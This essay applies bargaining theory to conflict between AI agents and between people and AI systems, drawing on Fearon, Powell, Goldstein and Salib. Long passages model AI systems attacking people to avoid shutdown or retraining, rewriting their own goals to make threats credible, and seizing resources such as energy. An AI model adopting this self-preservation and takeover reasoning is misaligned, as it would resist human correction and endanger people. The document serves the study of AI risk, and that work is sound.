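AI agents might have ways of proving their strength and intentions that countries lack. An agent could let a rival examine its code, or give the rival a copy of itself to question. If the strong designer in the earlier example could prove that it had an 80% chance of winning, it would. The chess player would then be right to treat a designer that offered no proof as weak. Economists call this unravelling, because each agent that proves its strength makes those that offer no proof look weaker.

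An agent may still keep silent if the proof would expose it to attack. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which a country has a strong army but a hidden weak point. If the country let its rival's inspectors assess the army, they would discover the weak point, and the rival could then attack it. The country therefore keeps them out. The rival, which thinks the army is probably weak, offers too little, and they go to war.

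In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each agent uses a program that reveals its private information only to rivals whose programs will disclose in return and carry out an agreed settlement. If a rival's program doesn't meet those conditions, the agent's program withholds the information and punishes the rival. They prove that agents with these abilities can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium, one where no agent could do better without making another worse off.

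Each program's decision depends on what the other will do, so two programs that simulate each other could go on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton give each program a small chance of cooperating without checking, and coordinate these chances with a shared random signal. This ensures that the chain of simulations ends, but it also lets a dishonest rival exploit the program very occasionally.

They also describe how agents might do this without giving away their secrets. Each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report back only what the agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents.

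DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that this is an ideal. No present AI system or human institution is transparent enough, or able to bind itself well enough, to meet the scheme's requirements. An agent would have to prove that the code it had shared actually controlled its behaviour. Its commitments might be implicit in a complicated neural network, and agents trained by different developers might not understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly argues that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

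The proof also shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. Agents still have to choose it, and training may make them less likely to. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which a program trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach a deal with people more often than one trained to imitate human negotiators. The bargaining involved no threat of violence, but the program faced the same trade-off as A did when it demanded 75.

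Clifton also worries that AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. Even then, an agent might put off becoming transparent because the work would let a rival get ahead. Some agents may also be so complex that a rival could learn how willing they were to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. A partial improvement could make things worse, since an agent that can make its threats more credible may decide to make more threats.

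### Commitments that collide

Two sides could still stumble into a fight even if each knew the other's strength and costs. Baliga and Sjöström quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a buyer and a seller know each other's limits and whoever makes a firm offer first gets the better price. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. The two offers conflict and neither side can withdraw, so there is no sale.

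Suppose the chess player and the battery designer now share the supply equally, each with 50. Each has an even chance of winning a fight and would lose 10 whether or not it won, so fighting is worth 40 to each on average. Either can try to lock itself into demanding 60, the most the other would concede to avoid a fight, and each attempt works half the time. If only one attempt works, the other agent gives in. If both work, they fight. The table shows an agent's average result before subtracting whatever it uses up in the attempt.

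| | The rival tries | The rival doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries | 47.5 | 55 |
| The agent doesn't try | 45 | 50 |

As long as an attempt costs less than 2.5, each agent does better by trying, whatever its rival does. So both try, and they fight a quarter of the time, even though neither wants a fight or misjudges the other's strength.

Making war more damaging doesn't help here. If each side lost 20 in a fight, the most that either would concede would rise to 70, and the advantage of trying against a rival that also tries would double from 2.5 to 5. Baliga and Sjöström show that, in a version where only each side knows what it loses by trying, war becomes more likely as it becomes more damaging. The hawk-dove game gave the opposite result because a hawk there won the same prize however damaging fighting was. Here, a frightened rival concedes more when war is more damaging, so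 there is more to gain by frightening it.

AI agents might be particularly good at committing themselves to a bargaining position. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI might change its own goals to make its promises and threats credible, provided other agents could at least partly observe the change. It might, as Omohundro suggested, add a desire for revenge, which could deter attacks on a planning agent that would otherwise flee. But if two agents had each come to prefer revenge to accepting less than 60% of what they were dividing, no deal could satisfy both.

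More flexible commitments might avoid this. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, describes agents that choose programs to bargain for them. One program might demand everything if it could prove that its rival would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Two copies of that program would agree on an even split, but either copy would end up fighting a program committed to taking 70%.

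Before bargaining starts, an agent might refuse to learn about its rival's commitments until it has made its own, so that the rival can't gain by committing first. The rival can do the same, and both may then lock in demands that conflict. Because the post doesn't assume that agents correctly anticipate each other's commitments, it is a better guide to this danger than a theorem about equilibrium. But it assumes that commitments are fully credible and that nobody has private information, so it leaves out the problems that Fearon emphasised.

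Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance to try a second round of bargaining if their first commitments conflict, and a third if that fails, before they fight. Clifton also suggests that developers could give an AI a surrogate goal, which means training it to treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its owners really value. A rival could then threaten to simulate clouds instead, and carrying out that threat would be harmless if bargaining broke down. However, the rival must believe that the AI really cares about the clouds, or it will keep threatening what the owners value.

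## When changing power makes an early attack rational

Even if the chess player and the battery designer had no secrets from each other and agreed on who would win, a commitment problem could still make them fight. The designer is adding machines, so next year it may be able to take far more by force than this year's deal gives it.

Powell (2006) turned to this kind of explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* because he thought hidden information explains some wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, though both sides usually know each other's strength well after a few years of fighting. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

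### Why the weakening side attacks

Suppose the chess player would win a fight 80% of the time this year but only 30% of the time next year. The dam yields electricity worth 100 in each year. A fight destroys a tenth of each year's supply, and whoever wins a fight this year keeps the dam for both years. For simplicity, there is no solar farm and the fight causes no other losses.

If the chess player attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 90 × 2 = 144. If it keeps the peace, the designer can give it at most the whole supply this year, worth 100. Next year the designer could expect 0.7 × 90 = 63 from a fight and won't accept less, which leaves the chess player at most 37. (The designer could offer it as little as 27, which is what it would expect from fighting then.) Peace is therefore worth at most 137 to the chess player, so it attacks.

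The attack reduces their combined total from 200 to 180, and the designer expects only 36 of the 180. Both would do better if the chess player took 100 this year and 50 next year. But next year the designer would have no reason to settle for 50 when it could expect 63 by fighting. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising side would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, but both sides know the guarantee will be worthless once that side is dominant.

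An attack meant to forestall a long-term loss of power is called preventive. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

The designer's best credible offer is only 7 short of what the chess player expects from attacking. If a third party lent the designer 10 to hand over this year, peace would be worth up to 147 to the chess player, and the designer could repay the loan next year and still be better off than after a war. But Baliga and Sjöström point out that the lender would have to trust the designer to repay.

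### How large a shift is dangerous?

In the two-year example, the chess player's chance of winning next year would have to be below about 38% for an attack to pay. The designer can offset a large shift because this year's supply is half of everything at stake. If the dam will last for a very long time, one year's supply hardly matters, and Powell's condition for war becomes:

(p now − p later) × (1 − d) > d

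The left side is what the chess player loses by fighting later instead of now, as a share of each year's supply. The right side is the share that a fight would waste. With d = 0.1, a fall of more than 11 percentage points in the player's chance of winning is enough to cause war. With d = 0.2, the limit is 25 points, the same as the limit for a disagreement about the odds.

Patience makes war more likely here, though it often helps rivals cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. Baliga and Sjöström explain that the loser of a war is eliminated and can't punish anyone, while the winner enjoys the prize for as long as it lasts.

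### Why the rising side waits

The battery designer has the opposite incentive. It expects 36 from fighting now, but at least 63 from giving up the entire supply this year and bargaining next year, so it should be as agreeable as possible until then.

Hitler told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945. He was ready to act sooner if a good opportunity came up, and in 1939 he thought one had. Powell doubts that Hitler would have forced the crisis over Poland that spring if he had known Britain would stand firm. Germany would then probably have kept the peace longer, and other countries might have taken the delay for moderation.

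An agent's present restraint is therefore weak evidence that it will stay peaceful. Suppose an observer thinks the designer is equally likely to be permanently peaceful or waiting for an advantage. A peaceful designer never attacks, and a waiting one that expects to be much stronger soon has perhaps a 5% chance of attacking this year. After a quiet year, the observer should raise its estimate that the designer is peaceful from 50% to only 51%. If the designer had stopped growing and an aggressive one had a 50% chance of attacking that year, the same quiet year would raise the estimate to 67%. Restraint is the strongest evidence of peacefulness when an agent passes up a good chance to attack just before it loses its advantage.

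Waiting isn't always safe for the rising side. Goldstein notes that it may foresee a preventive attack and strike first.

### When it pays to strike first

A pre-emptive attack aims to strike the other side before it launches an attack that seems imminent. It makes sense only if striking first gives an advantage.

Let c₁ and c₂ be the two sides' costs of war, as shares of the pot. The first side wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if its rival does. It will leave a peaceful division alone only if its share is at least p + f − c₁. By the same reasoning, the second side needs at least (1 − p) + f − c₂. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so peace requires:

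2f ≤ c₁ + c₂

Suppose the sides are evenly matched and a war costs each of them a tenth of the pot. If neither gained anything by striking first, each would accept 40%. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, each needs 55% to hold back, and no division can give both sides that much.

Powell treats this as another case of shifting power. A side that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its probability of winning may fall from p + f to p − f. If war destroys a share d of the pot, Powell's condition for war is the one above, with a fall of 2f.

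Fear can cause a war even when the condition for peace holds for most agents. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a case in which neither side knows how reluctant the other is to attack. In an invented example of their model, two sides share 100 equally, and each loses 10 if there is a war. A side that attacks a rival that holds back wins 80% of the time. If both attack, each has an even chance of winning. An agent that attacks also loses a further amount, which differs between agents and which only that agent knows. This amount is equally likely to be anything from 19 to 29.5.

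An agent whose private cost is below 20 attacks whatever it expects its rival to do, because attacking then yields more than 80 − 10 − 20 = 50, the value of its peaceful share. Only about 10% of agents have private costs this low. But a 10% risk of being attacked is enough to make agents with private costs of up to about 21 strike first, which raises the share of attackers to 19%. The higher risk leads agents with even higher private costs to attack, and this continues until everyone attacks, although every agent would prefer peace to a war in which both attack.

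One remedy is for an agent to visibly give up its means of attack. In a version of the model where agents must visibly mobilise before they can attack, some of those most reluctant to attack don't mobilise if determined attackers are rare enough, which makes peace possible again. An AI agent might do something similar by keeping its software off any machine that could reach its neighbour's controls, if the neighbour could check this.

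### When a long future favours war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that a long future together can make agents more willing to fight. A side that does better than its rival today may also do better tomorrow, so the rewards of victory can compound. One of these rewards is that the winner no longer has to arm against the loser.

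Suppose the chess player and the designer are evenly matched and each has to spend 25 a year on arms, as in the earlier contest over 100. Both have already spent this year's 25. A settlement gives each of them 50 this year and 50 − 25 = 25 in every later year. A fight would destroy 60% of this year's supply, so each would expect 0.5 × 40 = 20 this year. But the winner could then disarm and keep the whole supply, so each would expect 0.5 × 100 = 50 in every later year.

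| Later years | Settling | Fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 75 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |

With two or more later years, both sides expect more from fighting than from an armed peace. Dividing the supply differently would not make peace better for both, because over the three years an armed peace leaves them 200 to share and a war leaves 240. They would have 300 if both could disarm and trust each other to stay disarmed.

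President Eisenhower worried about a similar choice in 1953. Powell quotes a letter in which Eisenhower wrote that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. The United States did not attack.

*The Costs of Conflict* objects that models like this usually treat the damage from a war as independent of how heavily the sides have armed. If more weapons mean more destruction, cooperation becomes more likely. At the dam, two heavily armed rivals might wreck the turbines for good. If a war halved the supply in every later year, fighting would bring each side 25 a year afterwards, the same as an armed peace, so there would be no later gain to make up for the damage to this year's supply.

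### AI systems that keep growing stronger

Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would face an unusually severe version of this problem, with people losing power relative to AI systems. He gives three reasons to expect this shift. AI systems become predictably more accurate as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes acquire abilities suddenly. Developers also already use AI systems to improve other AI systems, so each improvement could speed up the next.

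He also thinks some of the most important disputes would be about power itself. An AI might want the right to improve itself, and people might want to keep an off-switch. Any compromise on either would make one side stronger in the next round of bargaining. Civil wars raise a similar problem. Baliga and Sjöström explain that a settlement often requires rebels to give up their weapons, after which the government has less reason to keep its promises to them. If an AI accepted an off-switch, people would likewise have less reason to keep their promises to it.

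Fearon showed in a 1996 paper that two sides can bargain peacefully over something that affects their future power, as long as small concessions cause only small shifts in that power. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate this with a version of his model. Suppose a rebel group controls 10% of a country's resources, and its chance of winning a war is 50% plus 0.4 times its share of the resources. War costs each side a tenth of what the resources are worth. To satisfy the rebels in a single step, the government would have to raise their share to about 67%, but it would rather fight than let them have more than 64%.

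If the government can instead make a new offer every period, it can raise the rebels' share to 17%, then 24%, then 29%, gradually approaching 67%. (These figures assume that a payoff is worth 10% less for each period it is delayed.) Each share is just large enough to keep the rebels from fighting until the next offer. The government also does better than it would by fighting, because it keeps most of the resources in the early periods.

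This suggests that Goldstein gives up too quickly on a compromise over self-improvement. He argues that a limited right to improve would bring a limited shift in power, but Fearon's agents can bargain over limited shifts. People could allow one small upgrade at a time in return for something they wanted, and stop if the AI broke the terms. An off-switch could likewise cover only a few of the AI's machines at first.

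Sudden jumps in ability are a better reason to worry, as Goldstein recognises. If a small upgrade might unexpectedly make an AI much more powerful, people can't hand over power a little at a time. Powell finds that when war destroys a fixed share d of the benefits and the weakening side makes the offers, a jump has to exceed d/(1 − d) to cause war. If the rising side makes the offers, a much smaller jump can be enough. But a jump in an AI's abilities may not bring an equal jump in its chance of winning a war, which also depends on things like access to weapons and electricity.

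### What if growth is gradual but unstoppable?

Fearon's result covers shifts in power that the concessions themselves cause. AI systems may also grow stronger regardless of what the two sides agree to, because developers keep investing in them. Baliga and Sjöström treat such outside shifts separately and show that these can make war unavoidable. A slow shift can be less dangerous than a sudden one, because the rising side has more time to compensate its rival.

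Suppose the dam yields 100 units a year for ten years and d = 0.1. Attacking in the first year is worth 0.8 × 90 × 10 = 720 to the chess player. If its chance of winning drops to 30% after one year and stays there, peace is worth at most 100 + 9 × 37 = 433, so it attacks.

If the chess player's chance of winning instead falls in equal steps from 80% in the first year to 30% in the tenth, the two can avoid fighting. The chess player could take the whole supply for three years, then give the designer 3 units in the fourth year, 13 in the fifth and ten more each year after that, up to 63 in the tenth. The chess player would get 769 units in total, and neither side would gain by attacking in any year.

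However, this arrangement can fail if the prize lasts long after the shift ends. If the dam lasted 20 years and the chess player's chance of winning stayed at 30% for the second ten years, attacking in the first year would be worth 1,440 to the chess player, and peace at most about 1,304. The designer couldn't offer enough in the early years to make up for its later dominance. People and AI systems would presumably be bargaining over a very long future, so even steady growth in AI power could give people a reason to attack early.

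### Would a cap on AI capabilities help?

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. Slower growth would give people more time to measure what AI systems can do and to negotiate. The 20-year example suggests that slower growth might not be enough, because the total shift in power matters as well as its speed. A cap on capabilities would do more than slower growth to remove the reason for a preventive attack.

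A cap should in one respect be easier to impose on AI systems than on a rival country, because people decide how much data and computing power AI systems get. But developers compete with each other, and any of them could gain by secretly breaking the limit. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model by Debs and Monteiro in which one country can secretly invest in a new weapon, and its rival, which sees only unreliable signs of the investment, may attack on suspicion. Even a generous peace offer may not dissuade the first country from investing, because the more it cares about the future, the more it gains from a permanent advantage.

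A cap could also make the AI the side that is losing power. Suppose an AI has some chance of winning a conflict today and learns that people will freeze its capabilities next year while they strengthen their own defences. It would then have the chess player's reason to attack early. People would do better to impose a cap while AI systems still have almost no chance of winning, and to avoid announcing it long before it takes effect. Goldstein's proposal seems worthwhile under those conditions, but somebody would have to enforce the cap for as long as the danger lasted, and the cost could grow to resemble Eisenhower's.

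### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's other commitment problem concerns what happens once fighting has started. Both sides may prefer a limited war to a total one, but neither wants to hold back alone. He represents this with the following payoffs for one side:

| | The rival limits the war | The rival wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| The side limits the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| The side wages total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

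With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Schelling argued that enemies reach this confidence through focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each expects the other to notice. A coastline can be a focal point, and so can the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons.

Focal points often depend on the two sides being alike. A country may spare its enemy's cities to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centers may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests separating civilian AI systems from military ones, or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Borrowing from the physicist Leo Szilard, he also suggests publishing a price list that matches each human city with a particular group of the AI's computers.

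A lack of focal points would make a war worse, but not clearly more likely. If both sides expect any war to become total, they have more reason to settle beforehand. But if striking first could completely disable the other side, the prospect of total war would make each side more afraid of being attacked first.

### Countries racing to build advanced AI

Countries could face the same problem with each other. The first to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might outgrow all the others, invent new weapons or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. No outside power could then make it keep its earlier promises. Its rivals might accept its lead if they could be sure of a share in the benefits, but without that assurance they have a reason to attack while they still can. Secrecy adds to the danger, since rivals can't tell from satellite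 photos of a data center which algorithms are running inside.

The strength of that reason depends on how destructive the attack would be. Under Powell's condition for a long-lasting prize, a war that would destroy half of what is at stake isn't worth starting, even to prevent a fall from certain victory to certain defeat. All-out nuclear war could easily be that destructive. Sabotaging a data center would destroy much less, so a far smaller shift in power could justify it if the attacker didn't expect escalation.

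A country that wanted to reassure its rivals could build an AI that refused to help it overpower them. Better lie detection might also let leaders prove that they meant to keep a treaty. Neither measure would be enough unless the rivals could check the AI or the lie detection results themselves. A leader who is sincere today may also change course or lose office, and the AI would have to keep refusing even if a government that no longer feared anyone retrained it.

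## When trade makes a rival worth more intact

So far the battery designer has been only an obstacle to the chess player, but the chess player could also buy its batteries. Suppose the chess player moves to the solar farm and uses the batteries to store power for the night, which leaves it 5 units better off each year after paying for them. Destroying the designer would end that gain.

The value of this trade today depends on the discount factor δ, the present value of one unit received a year from now. If the first gain comes immediately and the trade never ends, the trade is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ). That is 100 when δ = 0.95 and 25 when δ = 0.80. An agent has a low discount factor if it is impatient or doubts that the trade will last.

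The value of trade belongs in *a*, the best alternative to fighting, because the chess player gives up the trade by attacking, whether it wins or loses. Trade worth 25 raises *a* from 30 to 55 and the break-even probability from 0.71 to 0.89. Trade worth 100 raises *a* to 130, and then no odds could justify an attack. Trade worth 40 would be enough for that, because it raises *a* to 70, and even a certain victory brings only 80 − 10 = 70.

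These figures include only what the chess player would lose by fighting. If it could capture the battery factory and run it just as well, the batteries would be part of what it gained by winning. If another agent sold batteries that were nearly as good, the designer would be worth only the small difference in value between the two batteries to the chess player.

### A model in which both sides attack

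In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this reasoning to people and AI systems. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI. They consider AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want, and that could win or lose a war against people.

In their model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack aims to disempower the other side permanently, because a rival that recovers could strike back. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

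| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| The AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore its dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the other side does, and the same is true for people. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither did.

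Salib and Goldstein argue that current law puts the two sides in this game. An AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by only 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and the government would back that decision. A capable AI would foresee this and have a reason to act first. Threatening to punish it wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

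### Why a right not to be harmed does little

Salib and Goldstein think that forbidding people to delete an AI or change its goals against its will would achieve little, because people could still make the AI work almost entirely for them. A company that couldn't delete an old system could also give nearly all its computers to a newer one. Under such a ban, the AI would have to choose between attacking and obeying.

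| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| The AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

With these numbers, the right prevents war. People do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does, and an exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying but only 1,000 by rebelling. But if people became kinder and left the AI alone, it would gain by attacking them.

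The peace is also fragile. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and people will prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if they get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack in the original game brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. Everything the right gives the AI comes out of people's share, so people would always be tempted to take it back, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

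### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, all of which companies already have. An AI could then offer people a new vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked.

The next table shows how an enforceable contract changes a single sale, with the buyer's payoff first.

| | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
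|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the seller keeps it | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the buyer keeps it | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither keeps it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, the sale is a small prisoner's dilemma. A contract lets a court make a party that cheats pay what it owes plus legal costs, so each side does best by keeping its word. The other two rights protect what the AI earns. If it couldn't own property, anyone could take its earnings, and if people were free to damage it, their offers would resemble threats.

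People and AI systems couldn't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because the loser would have no court left in which to sue. But small sales can add up. Each one brings each side 3, so after 1,667 of them each side has more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. The full game then looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
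| The AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Trade, unlike a right not to be harmed, makes both sides richer, so neither has to give something up to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence from human conflicts. A 1999 survey by Barbieri and Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict, though this could be partly because countries at peace find it easier to trade. In a randomised trial by Jha and Shayo, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but it measured votes rather than decisions to attack.

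### How much trade would peace need?

The figure of 1,667 sales ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more sales are needed, but more sales are enough only if they are also more frequent. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, one sale a year forever, at 3 per sale, is worth 3/0.05 = 60. For the total to exceed 5,000, there would have to be about 86 sales a year.

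The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it had already earned from trade. That seems too favourable to peace. An AI that has used its computing power on its own goals has already achieved something, and a later war wouldn't necessarily undo it. In the appendix's simpler example, each sale brings 4 and a surprise attack brings 10, so three sales bring 12. But an attacker that made two sales, kept the earnings and then attacked would finish with 8 + 10 = 18. If earlier gains are safe, peace lasts only if the trade still to come is always worth more than an attack. This requires that neither side know when the last sale will be, because a side that knew would attack just before it. Salib and Goldstein say that their result needs a game with no fixed end.

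Even with a large volume of trade, war remains a stable outcome alongside peace. In the last table, each side does best by matching what the other does. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. If trade would bring each side 5,001, the AI should attack as soon as it thinks people are more than about 0.1% likely to attack. That threshold rises to 50% if trade would bring 6,000, and to 83% at 10,000.

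Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this is an assurance game. They suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, partly to show that people intend to cooperate. The gesture would be credible because people would give up profits they could have made by controlling the AI, but it could lose its effect if people came to regret it. They also argue that even after the rights became part of everyday life, people would unite to override them if AI systems did something terrifying. That possibility makes early rights safer for people, but it gives a peaceful AI a reason to fear losing its rights because of what another AI does.

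### Is the starting game really a prisoner's dilemma?

Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case, and they accept that the starting game might be different. If a surprise attack brought only 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the war wrecked factories that both sides needed, each side would prefer to leave a peaceful rival alone. That would make the starting game an assurance game even without new rights, and an AI would attack only if it thought the chance of people attacking first was more than one in three.

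How to prevent an attack depends on which game the two sides are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, an AI attacks even if it is sure that people won't, so reassurance doesn't help unless peace also becomes more valuable. In an assurance game, a credible promise not to delete the AI could be enough. The case for contract rights is therefore strongest if AI systems would gain a lot from a surprise attack, which is also when people would need the most trade to make peace worthwhile.

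### Do people and AI systems act as single players?

The model treats all humanity as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein argue that this may be realistic for the AI side, because a million copies of a system with identical goals could act as one. They also think the first human-level AI might draw investment away from its competitors. The second argument is less convincing if several companies reach that level at about the same time.

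Humanity fits the assumption worse. A company that deletes a misaligned AI gets a better product, while most of the danger from retaliation falls on everyone else. Suppose the deletion is worth 10 to the company and has a 1% chance of starting a war that would harm the company by 100 and everyone else by 100,000. The company's expected gain is 9, and everyone else's expected loss is 1,000. The company would therefore go ahead with a deletion that humanity would refuse if it acted as a single agent.

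Having several AI systems might help keep the peace. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" and argues that AI systems would value it as protection from each other as well as from people. This gives a weaker AI a good reason to defend the contract. The strongest AI, which people would most need to restrain, would need that protection least.

### Who would make a strong party keep its word?

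A court can make an AI pay its debts only if the state behind the court can overpower that AI or seize its computers. Once the AI is too strong for that, the threat of losing future trade has to keep it honest. Salib and Goldstein discuss research by Robert Ellickson, who argued that close-knit communities settle disputes largely through informal norms and reputation. But Salib and Goldstein doubt that such norms would be enough in a huge economy where most trading partners are strangers.

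They still think the law would matter, because it coordinates individual people. Even a judge who saw the advantages of trading with AI systems would be unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the AI were legally property.

At first, though, people would be the stronger party, and an AI without a vote might fear that they would tax away its earnings. Salib and Goldstein reply that many countries let foreign companies and immigrants make contracts without letting them vote, and few tax them so heavily that those contracts become worthless, because this would destroy the benefits of trade. But one of their own examples shows that the benefits of trade protect a merchant only from people who would share in the loss. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their property. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones as a result, but the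 Inquisition kept what it seized and the king could do little to stop it.

### Would AI rights rule out an off-switch?

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a procedure for shutting down dangerous AI systems would be at least as safe and feasible under a system of rights as when the law treats AI systems as objects. Some experts worry that AI rights would make such shutdowns illegal, but human rights often conflict with each other, and courts already have ways of balancing them.

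That may answer the legal objection, but an off-switch also affects how much an AI values trade. Suppose an AI gains 5 a year from trade and has a discount factor of 0.95, so the trade is worth 100 to it. If it faces a 10% chance of shutdown each year whatever it does, its discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the same trade is worth only about 34. If people shut down only systems that attack or break the rules, the trade is still worth 100 to an AI that does neither. An AI therefore has more reason to avoid conflict if it can tell what would get it shut down, and a fair hearing would help it tell.

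### Could trade pay for a later war?

Trade makes an AI richer, and it could spend the money on weapons or on making itself more capable. In the battery example, trade worth 25 raised the chess player's break-even probability to 89%. If the profits also raised the player's chance of winning from 60% to 95%, it would switch from keeping the peace to attacking.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for very weak or very strong AI systems, because people can control the weak ones regardless and the strong ones could win with or without rights. Rights matter for systems in between, which the model predicts would attack if they had none. Granting those systems rights would at worst delay a war that was coming anyway.

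But they recognise that delaying a war can make it worse. Suppose an AI would win a war today 40% of the time and a later one 95% of the time. If war is certain without rights, people are better off granting them as long as the resulting peace has at least a 58% chance of lasting. If an AI without rights would attack only 30% of the time, people would lose only 12% of the time, and the peace would need at least an 87% chance of lasting. The reply therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the starting game is a prisoner's dilemma.

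As their main safeguard, Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. AI systems might also have to record how they use their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a system behaves. For similar reasons, they would not have a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their abilities private.

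These limits could clash with stronger versions of AI rights. *Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. A regulator might then struggle to demand a copy of the weights, and a court couldn't easily take away the computers of an AI that broke the rules.

People could also give an AI more to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems took over. This would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on simpler hardware. The system would be less of a deterrent to an AI that had stockpiled enough chips.

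None of these measures prevents an AI from gaining control without attacking. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and get 10% richer each year, while people get 2% richer. After about 61 years, the AI systems own half of everything. This counts as peace in the model, but people would have a much smaller share of the wealth to defend themselves or trade with.

### When people's work is worth less than what they use

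Economists have a standard reason to think trade could continue even if AI systems one day did every job better than people. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Her accountant, Betty, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in doing taxes, which means she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on them.

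For the same reason, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its computers, even if its robots could do the work better. Suppose that doing a repair itself would use computing power worth 100 to the AI, and a person would do it for a vaccine formula that takes resources worth 20 to produce. The AI gains 80 by hiring the person. As the AI gets better at finding primes, its computing power becomes more valuable to it, and so does the person's help.

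However, comparative advantage shows only that an AI does better by trading with people than by leaving them alone. It could do better still by taking what they have. Suppose people's work is worth 5 a year to an AI, but they use land and electricity that would be worth 8 a year to it. Suppose also that the AI would certainly win a war but lose 30 fighting it.

| Discount factor | Value of trading with people | Value of taking their resources, after the cost of war |
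|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 160 − 30 = 130 |

In this case, the patient AI attacks while the impatient one keeps the peace, because the seized resources bring in more each year than trade does. The battery designer was safer with a patient AI because the prize for attacking was fixed, while the gains from trade kept coming.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can fail in this way. An AI can copy itself, but it needs chips and power to run the copies, so its work is limited by whichever is scarcer. If chips are scarcer, it has a reason to hire people, who don't need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarcer, it would do better to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", because people need energy too.

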